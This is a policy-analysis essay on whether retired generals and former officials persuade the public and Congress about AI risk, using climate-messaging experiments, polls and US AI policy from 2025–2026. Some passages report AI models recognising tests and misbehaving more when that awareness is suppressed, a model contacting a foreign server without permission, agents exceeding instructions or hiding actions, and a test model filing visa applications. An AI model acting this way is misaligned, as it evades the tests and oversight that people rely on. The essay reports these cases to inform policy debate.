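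The study tested two appeals. Each had five versions, four with a named source and one without, which made ten groups of 178 to 192 people. The margin of error for comparing two groups was about 10 percentage points. Only 30% of the participants were Republicans, or about 56 in each group, so the margin for comparing Republicans was more than 18 points.

Even if a general could raise Republicans' agreement from 45% to 55%, a gain campaigners would welcome, an experiment with 56 Republicans in each group would detect the effect less than one time in five. Any statistically significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because a true difference of 10 points would reach significance only if chance made it look like 18 or more.

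To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need about 390 Republicans for each version of the text, or about 1,300 participants per version in a sample like this one. A similar experiment on AI could cost much less if it recruited only Republicans and compared only two or three speakers.

### The soldier or the security message?

Conservatives who respond to a general's warning that climate change threatens military bases may be responding to the messenger or to the national security argument. Motta, Ralston and Spindel (2021), in *A call to arms for climate change*, varied the messenger and the argument separately. In May 2019 they showed 1,702 American adults one of five short articles. Four were opinion pieces in which either a climate scientist or a soldier warned about either environmental damage or threats to national security. The fifth, included for comparison,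 was about the history of baseball.

The soldier had served in the Army for ten years and was not a senior officer. Motta and colleagues thought ordinary service members might be more credible than generals, because both parties have used retired generals as political spokespeople.

Among the most conservative people, the predicted share who believed that humans cause climate change was 16% after the baseball article and 38% after the soldier's article on security. The predicted share who thought climate change very or extremely dangerous was 19% after the baseball article and 31% after the soldier's, a difference that was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

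These comparisons with baseball show that the soldier and the security message had an effect together, but not which of them caused it. Separating the two requires comparing the soldier with a scientist making the same argument. Motta and colleagues give the percentages in the first and last rows of this table, and the other rows follow, to within about a percentage point, from the coefficients they published.

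| Article | Most conservative people who say humans cause climate change | Most conservative people who call it very or extremely dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| History of baseball | 16% | 19% |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 23% |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 19% |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 27% |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 31% |

Replacing the scientist with a soldier changed belief that humans cause climate change by about one point. Reading about climate change from any messenger accounted for most of the effect, and the security argument may have added a few more points.

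The soldier scored slightly higher than the scientist on concern, but only when writing about security. On the environment, the scientist scored about four points higher. This would make sense if readers want speakers to stick to what they know, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A true gap of ten points in either direction would also fit the data. The soldier also wrote for The Military Times and the scientist for Scientific American, so even a clear gap could have come partly from the publication.

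Smaller studies don't settle the matter. Indiana University's *Speaking Through Security or Health* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,115 people that compared security and public-health arguments but didn't vary the speaker. Participants' party mattered much more than which argument they read, which suggests that a security argument is not enough by itself.

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, Brown (2020) found that people with practical experience persuaded climate sceptics significantly more than academics or scientists did, while the theme (immigration, national security or climate science) made no significant difference. This is nearly the opposite of what the table suggests. If Brown is right, some of a retired general's advantage might come from having practical experience rather than from having been in the military. A former power-station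 manager might then be just as persuasive on climate, and a former AI engineer on AI.

### When citing the military backfired

The clearest result against military messengers comes from Gainous, Payne and Merry's *Do source cues or frames matter* (2021). They attributed statements about climate change to either the US military or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and described the threat as one to either national security or the economy. Citing the military generally weakened belief that humans cause climate change, among both Republicans and Democrats. Citing the EPA had a more positive influence.

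This is surprising, because the military was the most trusted public institution in the country and Republicans have often attacked the EPA. Gainous and colleagues conclude that neutral, non-partisan sources matter most. Another possible explanation is that readers thought the EPA had more standing to speak about climate policy, because working on it is the EPA's job and not the military's. If so, general trust would be a poor guide to who can persuade people about a technical subject.

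The result also differs in its speaker, which was an institution, "the US military." Bolsen and colleagues used a group of military leaders, and Motta and colleagues used one soldier with a career and a point of view. None of these three designs quite matches letters about AI, which former officials sign as individuals.

*Institutional Cue-Giving and Persuasion* tested the military as an institution, using a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. The researchers told some participants how much strategic importance the military attaches to climate change, then measured participants' concern and their support for environmental spending. According to the abstract, the researchers expected a trusted source to be effective, perhaps most of all when it takes an unexpected position. The abstract gives this reasoning but no results, so it isn't evidence that the approach works.

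### A retired general on Facebook

Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested military and other messengers with online advertisements that people could scroll past. These conditions are more realistic than those of a survey experiment, in which people read an article because they are paid to. The Journalist's Resource describes the study's method.

From 19 July to 20 August 2019, the campaign showed short video advertisements on Facebook, YouTube and other websites in two competitive congressional districts, near St. Louis and Atlanta. The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes would get the advertisements. They surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in the chosen ZIP codes. People in those ZIP codes received about seven videos on average.

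| After the campaign | Republicans without the videos | Republicans with the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans cause global warming | 19% | 29% |
| Global warming will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

The second survey included 540 Republicans. If about half of them lived where the advertisements ran, each difference has a margin of error of about eight points. The true margin is probably larger, because the researchers randomised ZIP codes rather than individuals. The 16-point difference on future generations is still large, but the seven-point difference on whether warming is real could be chance.

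Only one of the four people in the videos was a military figure, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, who talked about rising seas at military bases. The others were Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian who studies climate change; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. No group of ZIP codes received only Keys's videos, so nobody can say how much of the change, if any, was due to him.

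The campaign also can't show that the messengers mattered more than the facts, because no group saw the same facts from someone else, such as an unknown scientist. Although the makers designed the videos for Republicans, Democrats changed by about the same amount. The share of Democrats who said humans cause global warming was 85% with the videos and 76% without them. The facts alone would probably have had some effect on both parties.

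The advertisers also aimed the videos at conservatives "in the middle of the spectrum on climate change beliefs" and ran them as often as possible, according to Grist. By contrast, most voters never see a letter to a congressional committee, and those who do will probably read one news story about it. If advocates want to use retired generals to reach conservative voters about AI, this study supports buying advertisements more than it supports collecting signatures.

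### Would a Republican politician do better?

Advocates could also look for Republican politicians, instead of generals, to be messengers. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested Republican politicians as messengers on climate science in a study of 1,338 people, and described the results in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). All participants read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some then read a correction from either scientists, Democratic politicians or other Republican politicians.

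The correction worked best on Republicans and independents when it came from Republican politicians. Those who read that version rated climate change as up to 15% more serious than people who read the scientists' correction. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republican politicians are persuasive on this subject because they rarely speak out about it and doing so can hurt them politically. Their example is Inglis, the former congressman in the videos, who lost a primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

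Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, which means fewer than 70 for each version of the article. The result therefore has the same weakness as Bolsen and colleagues'. A later experiment, *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021), also casts doubt on it. The experiment tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines that cited a scientific consensus. Corrections endorsed by people from the reader's own party did no better than ordinary ones. Corrections endorsed by the other party were less credible to readers and may even have backfired.

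Benegal and Scruggs did not test any military speakers, but Bolsen and colleagues tested both Republican and military leaders. Republican leaders did better than military leaders at persuading Republicans that climate change threatens the environment, and military leaders did better at persuading them that it threatens national security. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. An advocate could reasonably treat the two as about equally promising, and ask a Republican politician to speak about the overall danger and a military leader to speak about its military side.

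AI safety advocates already have some Republican politicians to work with, such as Hawley, Dunn and Moran. If party matters as much as these experiments suggest, a speech by one of them could sway Republican voters more than another retired admiral's signature, though the speaker would also risk more.

### Changing beliefs without changing policy

Most former officials who write about AI want a change in policy, but the climate experiments are least encouraging about policy support. Motta and colleagues asked about four policies, including limits on power-plant emissions and tougher fuel standards for cars. None of the study's articles changed conservatives' support for these policies, even though the soldier's article on security had changed their beliefs.

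They offer several explanations. Climate policy is technical, so people may not connect it with their beliefs about the climate. The four questions may not have covered the policies people would have changed their minds about. The articles also did not recommend any policy. This last explanation is the most hopeful for AI, because letters from former officials nearly always recommend one. But the appeals used by Bolsen and colleagues did call for action on clean energy, and military leaders still had no clear effect on Republicans' support for it.

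Little is known about whether the effects last. Bolsen's and Motta's teams both questioned participants in the same session as the reading, and Motta's team warns that people may forget a message within days. Goldberg's team did not measure how long its campaign's effects lasted. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment on source credibility, the advantage of a credible source had nearly disappeared after four weeks. A bill can take a year or more to pass, so one warning from a general is unlikely to sustain voters' support until then.

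Survey experiments probably also overstate the effect because participants hear only one side. In real life, as Motta and colleagues point out, conservatives who hear a military warning about climate change also hear Republican politicians play down the danger. The same is true of AI, where Sacks has defended the chip sales that Montgomery opposes.

### Is AI enough like climate change?

None of these experiments was about AI, so using the climate results means guessing how far they transfer. The main differences are that Americans have not divided over AI as they have over climate change, which should help military messengers, and that misalignment is further from a general's expertise than flooded military bases are, which should make them less persuasive.

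Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, give the best reason to think that political division matters. In 2012 they asked 2,000 people about nine foreign-policy issues. Before each question, some participants read what experts recommended, while others read no recommendation. The text called the experts Republicans, called them Democrats, or didn't mention their party.

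All three kinds of expert changed the minds of both Republicans and Democrats about China's currency policy, an issue on which few in either party had agreed with the experts at first. The parties were already far apart on cap and trade (a market-based limit on greenhouse gases) and a possible air strike on Iran. On those issues, experts with no stated party made little difference, and experts with a party drove Republicans and Democrats further apart. On issues in between, experts with no stated party could still persuade people, but experts from the opposing party could not.

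Some climate policies divided the parties less than others. Only 18% of Republicans supported cap and trade, compared with 59% of Democrats, but 52% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats wanted to invest in technology to make the military less dependent on fossil fuels. Republicans may find it easier to support a policy that helps the armed forces, whoever proposes it.

The February 2026 Morning Consult poll suggests where some questions about AI fall on this scale. Large majorities of both parties wanted a human to make the final decision to use lethal force, so that question doesn't divide the parties, but it also leaves a general few people to persuade. The parties were 26 points apart on using emergency laws to make an AI company comply, the same gap as over military fuel in 2012. If AI follows the pattern Guisinger and Saunders found, a retired officer whom Republicans see as non-partisan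 could still persuade some of them on that question, but one they see as a Democrat could not.

The poll did not ask about loss of control. If the parties have not taken sides on that issue, generals could be persuasive, but so could many other experts, including computer scientists, and advocates would have less need for a general. A military messenger is most useful when Republicans have begun to doubt the usual experts but still listen to some people outside their party.

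AI may become more partisan, as climate change did. Brown recounts that George H.W. Bush campaigned on global warming in 1988 and said that environmental issues "know no ideology". The gap between the parties in belief in climate change grew from 17 points in 2000 to 61 points by 2019. *Party Cues in the News*, which draws on nearly 200 opinion polls, an analysis of media coverage and an experiment with 3,000 people, argues that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic leaders who spoke up about the climate.

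Organisers of letters about AI may get more news coverage by adding a famous official from the Obama or Biden administration, but this may also lead Republicans to see AI risk as a Democratic issue. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, Republicans who read the environmental appeal from Democratic leaders became more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax, though that result is uncertain. A letter signed only by people who served Republican presidents would get less attention but might do more good.

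Military messengers can draw less on their own expertise when they discuss AI misalignment than when they discuss climate change. Golby, Feaver and Dropp studied how senior officers' opinions affect public support for using force, in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*. According to Motta and colleagues, they found that Republicans in particular take those opinions seriously. Autonomous weapons are closely related to the use of force. On climate change, Keys could point to bases that rising seas were already affecting, but a general who talks about misalignment has to rely on what AI researchers report.

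In the climate experiments, the soldier and the military leaders both seemed to do worse with conservatives when they talked about the environment instead of security. This is a slight hint that ordinary conservatives notice when military speakers go beyond their field. Members of Congress and their staff probably notice more, because they hear from many witnesses and can ask them the basis for their opinions. None of these experiments tested legislators, although most of the former officials' letters are addressed to them.

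Listeners may also take away a different warning from the one the general gives. When military leaders made the environmental appeal, participants overall rated climate change 0.35 points higher on the five-point scale as a threat to national security, but their ratings of it as a threat to the environment did not clearly rise. The increase came mainly from Democrats, and Republicans moved little on either question. If something similar happens with AI, a general who warns that AI systems could pursue goals of their own might leave some listeners more afraid of enemy weapons but no more worried about misalignment.

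## Do these messengers turn the AI safety agenda towards competition with China?

Former officials probably reinforce a focus on China that Washington already had. There is little sign that they created this focus, or that it has pushed misalignment off the agenda. Their letters and testimony are mostly about rivals, but Congress gave loss of control much more attention in autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

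The case against these messengers has four premises:

1. Former officials know adversaries better than they know misalignment.
2. Their requests therefore centre on rivals.
3. Congress has limited attention, so concern about rivals displaces concern about misalignment.
4. Talk of rivals raises support for building AI faster.

The argument could hold without the first premise, which only explains the second. The third and fourth premises describe separate harms, and either alone would trouble someone who recruited a general to warn people about misalignment.

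### What former officials know

Most former officials who have spoken about AI fit the first premise. Pottinger and Feith could describe the chip rules from experience, while Browne and Beall relied on scientists when they warned about superintelligence.

But some security experts have learned about misalignment. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, presents misalignment as a practical problem for the armed forces. It starts with accidents that officers know well. In 1991, for example, a software error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. After such failures the military invested heavily in testing, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the rules in ordinary software, but they cannot trace a neural network's behaviour in the same way.

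Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, greater capability may only help it find them. Such a system can also pass its tests, because the wrong objective and the right one may produce the same behaviour until conditions change. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right. Conditions change constantly in war, and the enemy tries to change them.

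A retired officer who has seen weapons pass their tests and then fail in combat could explain this with some authority, and without taking any position on superintelligence. So the first premise describes the current messengers fairly well, but organisers could make it less true by briefing them differently. (CNAS has a tie of its own to the industry, since its chief executive is Richard Fontaine, the Anthropic trustee.)

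### What they ask for

The second premise also fits most of the record. Only two of the ten letters and articles compared earlier, and none of Feith's eight requests to the Senate, were explicitly about loss of control.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, turned from AI risk to competition with China in the same testimony. He told the House Intelligence Committee that AI presents a challenge similar to the September 11 attacks, when the government failed to take seriously a threat that did not fit its existing categories. Loss of control is an obvious candidate for such a threat, but Buchanan went on to say that America should keep leading in AI and do everything it can to "deny China these capabilities", according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

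Shanahan is an exception, because he often discusses China as a country to make agreements with as well as a rival. He challenged the usual story of an "AI arms race" in an interview, CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), and discussed how to avoid such a race in another, Faggella's *Jack Shanahan*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), he argued that only human leaders should decide to launch nuclear weapons, and cited the agreement between Biden and Xi as a sign of growing consensus. He has also talked publicly about unofficial meetings on AI between Americans and Chinese, the subject of CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026).

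A year later he was on the Washington panel where Hendrix asked the speakers to set China aside for a moment and say what Congress should do about AI. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered first. She asked what America is best at and how it could lead, and from there argued for openness and accountability. Duffy is a think-tank fellow rather than a general. Starting from American leadership is a common habit in Washington, and former officials did not introduce it.

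Former officials' policy requests seem to depend a good deal on their previous jobs. Those who worked on China policy want chip controls. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, talks about testing and human judgement. Browne, who spent years working on disarmament, wants an international ban on superintelligence, and two other former British defence ministers support the same campaign against extinction risk as he does. A ban may be easier to support in Britain because it isn't a contender to build the most powerful AI. Still, these examples show that a defence career doesn't have to lead to requests about China.

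### Does China crowd out misalignment?

No study seems to have tested the third premise. Displacement happens on a small scale, as it did when Moulton's time ran out just as Beall began to discuss superintelligence. Bills could also displace one another, because many people who want Congress to act on AI try to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill, and negotiators can agree on only a limited number of additions. The three export-control bills that Scott accepted in December 2026 will take up some of those places.

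But total attention to AI can grow. Hendrix read the panel a Wall Street Journal headline about Congress "suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat". That same month, Congress held one hearing on rogue AI and another on a possible agreement with China about catastrophic risks, and the export-control bills still advanced afterwards. If concern about China simply displaced concern about misalignment, the two should not have grown together. The July attack on Hugging Face probably increased attention to loss of control more than any former official reduced it.

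Concerns about AI safety and competition with China can conflict even when Congress has time for both. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby said that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. A rule that delays a new model for safety tests, for example, slows American developers in the race with China. This seems a more serious problem for AI safety advocates than a shortage of attention, because more hearings would not resolve it.

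### Does rivalry make people want to build faster?

A 2025 poll gives the fourth premise some support. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 American adults that April and May. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% when people were asked to suppose that another country was building them. The share who strongly supported such weapons roughly doubled, from 12% to 25%.

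The sample is so large that a 14-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same people seem to have answered both questions, so a few may have changed their answers because the second question prompted them to reconsider.

The rise is an effect of rivalry, not of the messenger, because Gallup did not attribute the claim that another country was building the weapons to a general, a scientist or a senator. A retired officer might tell voters about a rival's weapons, but they could just as well hear it from a news report. The officer matters only if more people hear or believe the claim as a result.

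The poll is also about weapons, while the premise is about building AI faster in general. Someone can want America to match a rival's drones and still want companies to slow the training of their most powerful models. Rivalry also isn't the only thing that raises support for military AI. In the Reagan Institute's poll that year, describing human oversight raised it by about as much as mentioning an advantage over China.

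### What happens when AI becomes a security threat

Former officials could affect policy by changing who in government is responsible for AI, even if they don't change what anyone thinks of China. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed the theory of securitisation. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing declares that it threatens the survival of something valuable, and an audience accepts this. Leaders can then justify measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, emergency powers or skipping the usual procedures. Responsibility also tends to move from regulators and legislators to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

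Retired generals and intelligence chiefs are well placed to declare a threat to national survival, because audiences already associate them with such threats. The threat they name could be an AI system that nobody controls, which would justify emergency steps to stop companies from building it. They could also name America's slow adoption of AI, which would justify emergency steps to remove whatever causes delay, including safety tests.

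In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that the dangers of being slow "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted new AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and he required contracts to allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon and Anthropic split over this last requirement seven weeks later.

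This is very close to what the theory predicts, since Hegseth used a claim about a wartime race to justify setting ordinary procedures aside. He wants to protect American military dominance, and he treats misalignment as acceptable if it serves that goal. He does not define "alignment", so he may have meant models that make mistakes or refuse lawful requests, as well as models with goals of their own.

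There is no sign that former officials influenced the strategy. Hegseth cites the administration's AI Action Plan and an executive order on AI dominance that Trump signed in January 2025, before any of the letters, and he mentions no retired officers. One of his targets resembles what Beall told Congress the previous June, that AI should reach soldiers in days instead of months, but companies selling AI to the Pentagon presumably wanted that too. Several former officials have since argued against its approach. The retired officers who backed Anthropic objected to how Hegseth enforced his contract terms, and Shanahan's advice in the survey's foreword, to invest in testing before racing, is hard to reconcile with the strategy's treatment of tests as a source of delay.

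### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is a less clear example. Its name refers to AI in general and isn't a response to the Superintelligence Statement. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

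Responsibility has moved towards the security agencies, since Clayton, who chairs the task force, is the Director of National Intelligence. But he previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). Two of the other three leaders hold civilian posts. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The fourth, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

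The task force's methods don't look much like emergency measures either. One of its purposes is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials believe outside audits and reports to company boards can rival government oversight because of their consequences under securities law. That is closer to how the government supervises listed companies than to how it handles a military threat.

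Loss of control is still on the agenda. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the President's science advisers to report on AI risk in three areas. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. If its 120 days began with that meeting, they will end around 12 February 2027.

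Company executives and serving officials seem to have influenced these events more than former officials did. Trump announced the task force's leaders days after he hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. Inside the administration, Curi reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development. Kupor said that everyone agrees with the president that "we need to win". Former officials may have advised either camp in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

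### Can measures against China also reduce misalignment?

Someone who fears misalignment could still support export controls because they allow more time for safety work. Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about theft. He is an AI researcher who used to head AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, so his authority comes from technical work, not a security career. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year, unless developers slow down. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence from an American company that was still developing it, and the company could no longer slow down even if it saw the system going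 wrong.

Export controls could help in the same way. A country two years ahead can spend six months on safety tests and keep most of its lead, but a country three months ahead cannot. As with Beall's recommendations, though, somebody has to decide to use the lead for safety. Hegseth wants to use it to go faster, and Kupor told Curi that Trump's orders are to let nothing hold up innovation. This argument for export controls would be more convincing if the letters on chips included requests for safety work as well as chip controls.

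Worry about rivals can also lead to rules that would catch a misaligned system. On 17 November 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton about AI and cyberattacks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They mentioned a security test in which Qwen, a Chinese AI model, tried to connect to a server in China without permission. They were also worried about AI agents that exceed their instructions or conceal their actions, whoever built them. They proposed the same standards for both problems, including secure places to test agents, limits on what agents can access and continuous monitoring.

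A model that an enemy has tampered with may behave much like one that became misaligned in training, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools can detect and reduce both problems. But misalignment can also arise without enemy interference, so officials who check only foreign models and suppliers would miss it in an American model.

Tests have limits too, because some models can tell when they are being tested. In certain tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A standard written to address Chinese tampering might not account for models' ability to recognize tests.

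In June 2026, Trump addressed both AI safety and foreign competition in a memorandum to the national-security agencies. He told them to adopt AI faster and to make sure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The request for controllable systems came five months after Hegseth played down imperfect alignment. Trump also told the agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, described the memorandum as "all about trust" in the title of his contribution to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

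### Does superintelligence distract from weapons in use now?

If attention is limited, talk of superintelligence could displace other concerns as easily as talk of China could. Some critics think the focus on superintelligence takes attention from AI that armed forces already use. The Brookings discussion *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (September 2026) was partly about whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats.

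Shanahan's comments on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show the kind of immediate threat a retired officer might have in mind. He wrote that nobody should consider using any current large language model in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and called even suggesting it "ludicrous". Marcus reprinted the remarks in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. A comment under that post also quotes Shanahan as sceptical that AI's current path will lead to human extinction.

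The critics have a point about urgency, since a chatbot's mistake has reportedly already brought American forces close to intercepting a Chinese ship. But the people who warn about superintelligence have not obviously neglected weapons. Beall signed both the Superintelligence Statement and the letter on autonomous weapons, and Shanahan, despite his doubts about extinction, wrote a foreword to a survey largely about losing control. The main obstacle to stricter rules on military AI has been the Pentagon, which wants as few restrictions as possible and presumably would even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

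AI companies can also turn a safety warning into an argument about China without the involvement of former military or intelligence officials. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

### What the government has adopted

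There are more binding rules on chips than on loss of control, as we would expect if former officials had turned policy towards China. The table lists the main federal examples discussed so far.

| Subject | Adopted in 2025 and 2026 | Proposed but not adopted | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | H20 sales stopped, then allowed; H200 sales allowed under conditions | GAIN AI Act; AI Overwatch Act and two other bills, pending in December 2026 | Chipmakers |
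| Military AI | Pentagon strategy; Trump's June memorandum | A legal requirement for a human decision to use lethal force | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| Loss of control | Voluntary accord with AI companies; voluntary reviews of new models; reporting system under construction | A ban on superintelligence; a binding agreement with China | Nobody, so far |

The measures on loss of control are the weakest. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", according to Stan, which means it is not legally binding. The Commerce Department runs the model reviews and, according to Curi, has already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

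An executive order of 2 June 2026 may matter more. Its stated aims in the Federal Register (2026) are to protect computer systems from outside threats and American technology from theft by adversaries. But it also seeks to give the government exclusive access to the most advanced models for 30 days before their release, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. In that time, officials could look for misalignment, or simply use the models before anyone else has them.

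Congress has done more to adopt and manage military AI than to limit weapons. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the Pentagon to bring in commercial AI, but also to develop rules for governing it and create teams to assess and oversee models. Overseeing models could help with misalignment, but it is far from what Carson and Beall requested.

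Former officials have worked hardest on the chip measures, but with little success, since the administration allowed sales of both the H20 and the H200 to China. Trump's advisers already wanted to compete with China but disagreed with the former officials about how to do it.

### What would show that the messengers caused it

The table cannot show why the government acted on one subject and not another. Presidents already have legal authority over exports and the armed forces, while a binding rule on loss of control would probably need a new law and tests that researchers are still developing. This difference alone could produce the pattern in the table, even if no former official had ever written a letter.

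The timing also suggests that the focus on China came first. Trump issued his order on AI dominance in January 2025. After the AI summit in Paris the following month, Lawfare hosted a discussion of whether governments were formally moving from AI "safety" to AI "security". The H20 letter came five months later. And because committees and advocacy groups choose their messengers, an existing focus on China may be why people like Feith get invited to speak.

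A better test would compare changes over time. Researchers could measure what share of each member of Congress's statements about AI concern loss of control, before and after some members meet former officials. They would then subtract the change among members who had no meeting from the change among those who did. If, for example, the share fell from 20% to 15% among members who had meetings and rose from 20% to 25% among the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the meetings, which is doubtful when members choose whom to meet.

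An organisation like Beall's AI Policy Network, which already holds private events for members of Congress, could solve that problem by offering every interested office the same briefing on misalignment and choosing at random whether a retired officer or a computer scientist gives it. Researchers could then ask staff what they remember, and record whether the member's next questions and bills are about misalignment or China.

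The main difficulty is sample size. Even with 100 offices in each group, the margin of error on a yes-or-no outcome would be up to 14 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only a large effect. Researchers could look for smaller effects in state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members in total and many of which are considering their own AI bills.
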